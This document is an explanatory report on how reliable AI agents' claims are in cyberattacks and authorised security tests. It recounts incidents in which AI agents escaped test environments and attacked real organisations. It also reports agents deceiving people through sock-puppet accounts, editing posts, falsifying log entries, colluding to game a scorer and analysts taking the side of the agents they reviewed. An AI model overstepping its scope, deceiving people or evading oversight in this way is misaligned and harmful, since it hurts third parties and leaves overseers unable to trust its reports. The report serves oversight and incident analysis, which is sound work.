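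Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attackers had automated everything from finding a flaw to using it to gain unauthorised access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious in the same article, describing the system as one set up to reach an "attempted break-in" without a person steering each step. A system can run unaided and still fail most of the time, so full automation alone doesn't show that the agents' claims have become reliable.

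This kind of attack also depends on fewer untested claims. If any website running the vulnerable software will do, the attacker doesn't need to know much about who owns it, and a successful break-in is already a useful result. It makes sense that full automation would appear in these attacks before espionage, where the attacker wants particular secrets from a particular ministry.

Other evidence suggests that unreliable output still hinders attackers. Otto reports that after the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which criminals used AI to write an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's developers.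 They planned to use it widely, but their mistakes in implementing it probably interfered with that plan.

The agent that Unit 42 studied also failed to break into any of its targets. It looked at about 100 of 25,209 possible systems and found three running vulnerable versions, but those three lacked the settings the attack required. The same attacker, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. The failure was obvious whether or not the agent reported it honestly, because it never gained access to the systems.

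*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides some evidence about attackers more generally. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of them (69%) used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, which an attacker can try out before using, and this was the most common use. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one system to another inside a victim's network. Over the year, the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The ratings don't measure whether attacks succeeded, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

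On this evidence, the obstacle Anthropic described in 2025 has become much smaller for attackers who mainly want access to many systems, because they can tolerate an agent that is wrong most of the time if a program catches the errors. The obstacle has shrunk less for attackers who need to know what they have taken and from whom, though they too can sooner reach the point where they have to work this out.

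### Whether unreliable reports protect victims

An attacker who can't trust an agent's report wastes effort, which benefits some potential victims. Attackers spend time on credentials that don't work, pass over systems they could have entered, and pay analysts to read documents anyone could have downloaded. An agency with real secrets may benefit the most, because someone has to pick those secrets out from everything else the agent has collected.

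An agent can also harm its own operator without reporting it. In Unit 42's case, the agent responded to a command by opening a file server in the wrong folder, which put the attacker's tools, target lists and session logs on the internet. The researchers learned about the campaign because of this mistake. Unit 42 believes the attacker didn't intend the exposure, because they had carefully deleted files elsewhere. The command had worked, so the attacker had no obvious reason to look for a problem.

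An attack that gains the attacker nothing can still be expensive for the victim. An organisation has to investigate an intrusion, replace its passwords and perhaps notify its customers even if the stolen files turn out to be worthless. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker got into the systems of hundreds of organisations but gained full control of only 12 networks. If failed attempts take almost no money or effort, unreliable agents may lead to more attempts.

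When nobody else checks an agent's claims, an attack can also reach targets the attacker meant to avoid. The PaperCut attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. According to GreyNoise, the list came from earlier campaigns and was in use the evening before the main wave of attacks. Yet 20 of the 440 compromised installations in GreyNoise's table (about 4.5%) were in countries on the list, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil.

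GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents departed from the list. The attacker's database may have placed some of the systems in the wrong country, so the agents could have followed the rule and still hit the wrong targets. Whatever the cause, the break-ins would not have revealed that the targets were wrong, because breaking into a print server works the same way in São Paulo as in Sydney.

Blackpoint Cyber found a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists, and GreyNoise counted victims in all four countries. The files don't explain the instruction. It may have been a correction by someone who had noticed the mistake, but it did nothing for the organisations the agents had already entered in those countries.

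The attacker probably wrote the list out of self-interest, perhaps to avoid trouble with particular governments, and most victims have no such protection anyway. The same weakness would matter more if an attacker had told agents to stay away from hospitals, or if a state had ordered them not to attack another state's power grid. Nothing in the attack would test an agent's claim that it had obeyed. Agents can also make such mistakes without a malicious operator. Agents under test have mistaken real systems for simulated ones, and in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

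A false report can also reach the victim. Anthropic found that criminals claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in the homes of one energy company's customers. If criminals made such a threat based on an agent's report, without testing the claim themselves, they might not know whether it was true, and the company would have to decide how to respond before it could find out.

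## Organisations that turn attacking agents on their own systems

Companies have long hired people to break into their computers and explain how they did it. The two sides first agree on which systems the testers may attack and what they may do there. Agents can now do much of this work. A company that uses them can check their reports far better than a criminal who uses agents to attack someone else, because the company can examine its own machines.

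The agent reports to the company that a flaw is real, that it found nothing else, and that it stayed within scope, meaning the systems and actions the company had authorised. A working demonstration can confirm the first claim. The second has no such proof, and checking the third requires records that the agent didn't write. In July 2026, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that agents under test had gone outside their exercises and acted against real people or organisations.

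### Showing that a flaw is real

A company can test whether an agent can read private files on a server by putting a long random string in one of them beforehand. An agent that returns the string must have reached the file or a copy of it, because the chance of guessing the string is close to zero. The agent does not need to open any customer's data to show that it has access.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used a similar principle. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted. To get credit, a system generally had to supply an input that triggered the flaw. The organisers then ran the program on that input, with added software that detects faults such as forbidden memory access. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found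 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

Someone other than the agent should repeat the attack on a clean copy of the system. An agent with wide permissions might switch off a protection while exploring and later report, truthfully, that the protection is off, but an attack that depends on this would fail on a clean copy.

Reproducing a flaw doesn't show how serious it is. A program may crash on an input that no outsider could send it. Google's Big Sleep, an agent that looks for flaws in widely used software, reproduces each flaw itself, and a human expert reviews the finding before Google reports it.

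People who receive reports without a demonstration can spend a lot of time on them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the volunteer-run project behind the data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of that year's reports had described a genuine vulnerability. About 20% looked like careless AI output. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, partly to remove the incentive to send them.

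At that rate, maintainers investigate 20 reports for every real flaw. Suppose they receive 100 reports, five of them genuine, and a program first runs each report's demonstration. If four genuine reports and one false one pass, the maintainers read five reports instead of 100, and four of the five describe real flaws. They miss the fifth genuine flaw, which may have been too hard to demonstrate.

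The quality of reports has since improved. In March 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux kernel, described a sudden change from worthless AI-written reports to good ones. Maintainers still have to fix the flaws that good reports describe, so a lower rate of false reports may not reduce their work.

### What a clean report is worth

An agent that finds nothing has no string to return, so its report is reassuring only to the extent that the agent was likely to find a flaw if one existed.

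Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its network has a serious flaw. If the agent would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 17%. If it would find the flaw only 30% of the time, the same report lowers the chance only to about 41%.

An organisation can estimate its agent's detection rate by planting flaws, as DARPA did. The organisers had a list of the planted flaws, so they could count the ones that every team missed. They had no list of the flaws that were already in the software, so nobody knows how many there were besides the 18 that the teams found. Planted flaws are an imperfect sample, because the people who plant them can only use kinds of flaw they already know about.

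OverclaimBench showed that agents readily claim to have done complete reviews when they haven't. Network logs can disprove some false claims of this kind. If the logs show no contact with a server, the agent didn't test it over that network. But contact with a server is weak evidence of a thorough test.

A mistaken clean report also does more harm to an organisation testing its own systems than to a criminal. When the agent that Unit 42 studied ruled out a list of targets, the attacker risked only a missed opportunity. A company that accepts the same conclusion about its own servers may leave a flaw open for years.

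### What a claim about scope depends on

"I stayed within scope" is also a claim that something did not happen, but it is easier to check if the company records the agent's network connections. The agent can act on another machine only over a network, so if every connection is recorded at a point the agent can't alter, a program can compare those connections with a list of permitted addresses. Any connection to an unlisted address refutes the claim, but a log without one supports it only if the agent had no way to connect that bypassed the recording point.

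Scope covers actions as well as systems. An agent may have permission to enter a database server but not to copy the customer records on it. A list of network addresses won't show whether the agent copied them, so the company needs the server's own logs.

The agent's results cannot replace these records, because the random string shows only that the agent reached the file. The agent could have got there through a supplier's network that the company had no right to authorise anyone to attack.

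To check the records, the organisation also needs a written scope that lists the systems the agent may touch. Without one, an agent can attack a stranger's computer and claim, with some justification, that it broke no rule.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a sealed test and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic looked for similar cases in 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

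All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

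Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the review, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It later reported that Claude had never tried to conceal what it had done. The transcripts Anthropic already had were accurate enough to reveal the break-ins, but nobody had read them to look for break-ins before the review.

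The first review also shows that finding no problems can be weak evidence that none exist. In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. The agent the company had used to search for relevant transcripts had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for outside investigators.

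Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Checking whether the search finds the known incidents again is a test like planting flaws. If the search had only a 50% chance of catching each incident, it would have caught all four about one time in 16, so its chance is probably higher than that. But a search with an 80% chance of catching each one would find all four about 41% of the time, and it would miss a fifth of any others. The company also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

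### How three models judged their targets

The three incidents in the July report involved three different models, and each responded differently to signs that its target was real.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched the web domain of a real one. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. In every run its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real. Twice it argued that the real company must therefore be part of the exercise, and it never stopped on the ground that its target was real.

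Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public collection that most programmers use to install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the 2026 date on the computers as proof that the environment was staged.

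A model's training data ends some time before anyone uses the model, so it should expect a later date and some unfamiliar names both on the real internet and in a simulation. In the terms of the opening section, this evidence is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so it should have left the odds roughly unchanged.

The third model, which Anthropic was using for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later found that the application belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

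In July, Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were too few to be sure. It mostly blamed the setup of the tests, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation.

By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The company had restarted the models from various points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. The research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 carried on even when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

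Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the results came from real systems, so the model could often read the evidence correctly when it wasn't in the middle of an attack. Similarly, the models that Khullar and colleagues tested judged a patch more accurately in a fresh conversation. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning in the incident as biased towards conclusions that let the task continue.

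Opus 4.7 rarely questioned whether it had permission, but it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented some of its attacks. Mythos 5's behaviour gives less reason to expect that such a statement alone would have been enough.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

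Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs by the other five models. If those models went out of bounds in 5% of runs, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs.

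In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and internet records.

When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to support the denial. According to extracts from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), it then thanked that account for its "independent verification". The maintainer refused the code, but one who counted endorsements would have had no warning that the same agent controlled both accounts.

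The agent also edited some of its earlier public posts to look harmless. Anyone who later used those posts to find out what it had done would have read a record the agent had revised.

On 28 July AISI's security team, which monitors the institute's whole network, noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test machine. AISI had not learned of the problem from the agents or the test's results. The staff running the evaluation began investigating within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself.

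AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

The AISI case makes it harder to blame Anthropic's incidents on the false statement about internet access. AISI deliberately gave its agents access, and some still attacked outsiders. A better candidate for a common cause is that the task seemed impossible to complete in the intended way. In Anthropic's tests, models looked elsewhere after failing to reach their targets, and in a number of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. This can't explain every case either, because agents in some other runs had the instructions they needed and broke the rules anyway.

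Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the AISI incident further in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation. They report that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. Asking an agent whether an action is in scope is therefore a poor safeguard, because the agent may correctly say no and still take the action.

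Some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new products, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The AISI case is evidence against this, because a government body reported its own failure and GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. Willison, a software developer, was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters had attacked real targets.

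### What carries over to a company's own tests

Both incidents happened in evaluations meant to measure the most a model could do, with safeguards switched off. A company that tests its network with a commercial agent would normally have those safeguards on. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a model on general release, would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. The rates from these evaluations therefore don't apply to ordinary company tests.

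The safeguards may also hinder legitimate work. Anthropic's filters block activities such as writing attack programs, but demonstrating a flaw convincingly sometimes requires one. So the company gives some partners reduced safeguards for defensive work, which puts them in much the same position as the evaluators.

Anthropic considers this kind of misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, "where Claude is not being instructed to conduct a cyberattack". That reassurance doesn't cover authorised security tests, in which Claude is instructed to conduct a cyberattack.

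Mythos 5's argument that nothing around it was real matters less to a company testing its live systems, because the agent's targets are supposed to be real. The agent has to work out whether a system belongs to the company. Opus 4.7 got this wrong when it treated a real company as a permitted target because the name matched and the connection worked. An agent has many chances to make the same mistake when a business's website shares a server with other firms or its suppliers run parts of its network. As with the PaperCut attacker's list of countries, a successful break-in won't show that the target was the wrong one.

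Newer models seem to be safer, but how much safer is uncertain. In a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These models always said that the environment was simulated before doing harm, and this time they were right, so their behaviour on a real network could be better or worse.

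### Who holds the scope, the logs and the power to stop

The owner of the systems should set the scope of the test in writing before it begins. A company can't authorise an attack on its supplier's computers, so the supplier has to agree separately or have its computers excluded. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks the organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt.

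It also asks them to phrase the boundaries as instructions. If somebody has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the agent a reason to conclude that whatever it can reach must be simulated.

The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, wrote its official guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests. The agency cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. After its own incident, AISI (2026) also says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The network itself therefore has to refuse connections outside the test's scope. A company testing a public website can't isolate the agent completely, but it can allow connections only to the addresses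 on its list.

| | Before the incidents | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access at Anthropic's partners | Open by mistake in some tests | Closed by default and verified before each evaluation |
| Internet access at AISI | Open on purpose | Restricted, and staff must justify granting it |
| Monitoring at Anthropic | Mostly reviews of a sample of transcripts after the event | Live monitoring that can block an action and end the run |
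| Monitoring at AISI | General network monitoring | Live monitoring of each evaluation, designed to flag or block actions |
| Design of the tasks | Some had no reachable solution within the exercise | Both bodies call for checks that the task is solvable as intended |

AISI announced its changes in the August report. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) confirms that by October AISI had made the changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations.

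The agent should not have access to the logs, and preferably they should be kept by people who aren't running the test. At AISI, the security team noticed the data transfers because its job was to watch the network. The evaluation team was looking at whether models could solve the challenge, and to a team doing that, an agent that breaks the rules to find a solution may look like one that is trying hard.

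A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it reads. Anthropic tried several kinds of monitor on the transcripts of its incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Another kind, which reviews the model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the agent's mistaken claim that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. A program that checks network addresses against a list isn't influenced by the agent's reasoning, but it will miss a forbidden action on a permitted machine. Using both seems sensible.

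People also have to act on the alarms. When Anthropic investigated a related problem, flaws in its training environments, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives. This risk is predictable when real problems are rare and most alarms are false.

Organisations should be able to stop a test without relying on the agent's cooperation or a person's quick reaction. AISI took only an hour to shut everything down, but did so three days after the trouble began. Mythos 5's package had run on 15 systems within about an hour of publication, so a person who didn't read an alert promptly could have been too late. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, then ends the task and alerts someone.

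*Securing AI testing environments* adds that operators should give agents short-lived credentials that can be revoked quickly, and should rehearse the emergency shutdown. Without a rehearsal, operators can't be sure that the shutdown works.

An agent should also be able to stop. In the fourth incident that Anthropic found, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. If an exercise can end only when the agent captures a flag, the agent has no approved way to report that the target is unreachable or that something looks wrong. Test designers can add such an option with little effort.

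Few of these arrangements are compulsory. Anthropic's requirements apply to organisations that run cyber evaluations of its models with reduced safeguards, but not to customers who use the models with safeguards in place. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes to develop best practice with the industry and states that AISI does not seek to impose rules on developers. A company that points a commercial agent at its own network will usually have to decide for itself who writes the scope, who keeps the logs and who can cut the connection.

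## Who investigates when the agents' own records are the evidence

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, hundreds of the agents being tested broke into Hugging Face. Investigators trying to work out what had happened relied mostly on the agents' transcripts and their messages to one another.

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to capture a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own environment, with no internet access and no intended way to contact the others. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of them joined the intrusion. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model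 that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its own summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with tests of this kind.

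### What the agents checked and what they assumed

The agents did a good deal of checking. Soon after they began exchanging messages, one of them suggested calculating the flags instead of capturing them. Another agent then captured a real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. When an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, a second agent reproduced the result and posted it before hundreds of others joined in.

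The agents also gave up theories that turned out to be wrong. Their environments sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. Agents dropped it after others reported restarts with plenty of memory free. One agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and the others soon pointed out that it hadn't come then.

Once the agents could calculate the flags, they could have submitted them and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that another model would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check. The agents spent days trying to get past a nonexistent reviewer, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

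The belief was a reasonable guess. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* points out that the published ExploitGym software does penalise flags obtained by an unintended route, so the agents may have assumed that OpenAI was using that software. The agents also tried to find out more about the scorer. But an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others how it had scored. The most successful experiment that Wijk and colleagues traced revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

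The agents could not have found this mistake by reproducing one another's results, because they had read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion from it. They could discard a bad theory about restarts because they kept seeing new restarts, but nothing they could see contradicted their belief about the scorer.

### Estimating what was missing

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 30 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also used roughly $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free.

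OpenAI had selected the transcripts, so the investigators needed a way to estimate how much was missing. They could check the transcripts against the message board where the agents had posted. Each message on the board should have had a matching action in the transcripts, so a message without one meant that a transcript was missing or incomplete.

On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but they found the agents behind only three of those in the roughly 285 transcripts they had at the time. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages concerning the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

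OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, they could identify only the agent, or an agent whose program had probably sent the message. They could not trace the last one at all.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a little over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because many transcripts have gaps, often where a restart wiped out recent work. A sample of 100 messages gives only a rough estimate of the first figure. If 3% of all messages had come from agents outside the set, a sample of that size would still include at most one of them about one time in five.

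The test also can't reveal anything missing from both records. It would not detect an agent that joined the attack without posting, or messages sent by another route. Agents could also have deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators think this is unlikely because the agents had little reason to do it.

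The tracing exercise led OpenAI to supply most of the transcripts. Until they had this larger set, the investigators did not discover that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified.

### When the log itself is in doubt

The log of tool calls is more trustworthy than an agent's report only while the agent can't interfere with the software that writes the log.

The falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise. In the reasoning that the investigators read, the agents were trying to fool a scorer they imagined, not people. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier entry. But they could not rule out subtler falsification, and their automated search had missed several cases that they found in other ways.

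OpenAI states in its report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied. OpenAI may have meant that no agent later altered an entry, or its monitors may read a different log. OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy in the report, which the outside investigators did not see before it was published.

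The agents also had trouble with their own records, because any of them could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and set off an unintended action. Some agents then started signing important messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. Valid signatures can show that the same agent wrote two messages, but not that either message is true. One agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

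A better safeguard is a second record that the agent can't reach. Hugging Face had one in its own platform's logs. It recovered logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, reconstructed about 17,600 actions from them, and compared these with the platform's logs. If an agent's log shows a harmless request and the server's log shows a harmful one arriving at the same moment, the investigator knows to believe the server's log.

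### AI analysts from the same family

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each had been only one million, a person reading 300 words a minute would have needed about 27 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which also needed checking. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent using stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another analyst to review the case, and it replied that the third analyst might have made the behaviour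 sound more worrying than it was.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators did not catch any analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie. GPT-5.6 Sol had already cooperated with other agents in work it knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to cooperate again.

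The investigators had outside evidence for some of the analysts' work. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so an analyst wrote a program to estimate this from the times when an agent had checked a clock. The investigators hid some of these known times and had the program estimate them from the others. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions for comparison.

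An analyst's claim that something happened is also fairly easy to check, because the analyst can cite the passage in the transcript and a person can read it. It can't cite a passage to show that something didn't happen. The analysts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried. They also found little evidence that agents had tried to deceive people. These important findings depend heavily on how carefully the analysts looked. Investigators could measure this by planting invented examples in some transcripts and counting how many the analysts report, as DARPA did with software flaws.

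Using a model from another developer would remove one reason for concern. Hugging Face did so partly by accident, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues ran into the same kind of filter until OpenAI let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without it.

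Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked whether the investigators had been free to use models from other companies. One commenter argued that relying on a model involved in the incident may be acceptable now but would fail completely if the models really were conspiring. That seems right. A different model might share errors with the agents it investigated, as pairs of models often do, but it would have less reason to protect them.

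### Three accounts of the same events

Hugging Face released its detailed timeline in late July. Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that OpenAI had not yet fully explained how its agents had got out. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published their investigation.

The strongest evidence that the agents were OpenAI's came from comparing records that the two companies had kept separately, so neither had to rely on the other's account of the connection, or on an agent's. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

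The accounts differ about what the agents wanted. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had analysts examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and that 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the analysts had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

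The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and many agents plainly had both aims, but the investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not. The agents' aims affect how to prevent such attacks. Hiding the answers better should help if agents attack a company to steal them, but telling agents how they will really be scored might help more if they attack because they have misunderstood the scoring.

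OpenAI's report is the main source on what the company knew beforehand. Agents were leaving messages for one another during training in May. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents overloaded the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

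Even after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these unflattering details. But no outsider has confirmed that the list of warnings is complete, or tested the company's statement that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope it had agreed with METR and Redwood.

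### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. The agreement excluded three questions that METR had earlier proposed for such inquiries: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

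OpenAI also set the period under review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give it as 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. Both versions exclude the agents' messages in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators had to paraphrase the rest. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

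This last restriction may have limited Wijk and colleagues the most. When Anthropic restarted its models from points in their transcripts, it found that it had been too confident about why they had attacked real companies. Wijk and colleagues could not do the same with the main model, so their account of its motives depends on what the model wrote at the time.

One critic on LessWrong called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, because METR and Redwood will need OpenAI's goodwill to get access next time. This critic praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Others thought that even a limited outside report was much better than having only OpenAI's own.

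METR concedes part of the criticism in its defence. In a note to the report, the investigators write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. They took no fee, though they accepted the free credits. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. They also state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the text mentions.

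That statement is valuable because it lets readers know when they are missing something. The report is also some evidence that OpenAI did not use its powers to suppress bad news, since it includes the falsified entries and the weaknesses of OpenAI's own model as an analyst. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, later called the incident "a major warning shot". The choice of questions probably limited the report more than the redactions did, since honest and complete answers to seven questions can still leave the public uninformed about others.

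### Auditors and air-accident investigators

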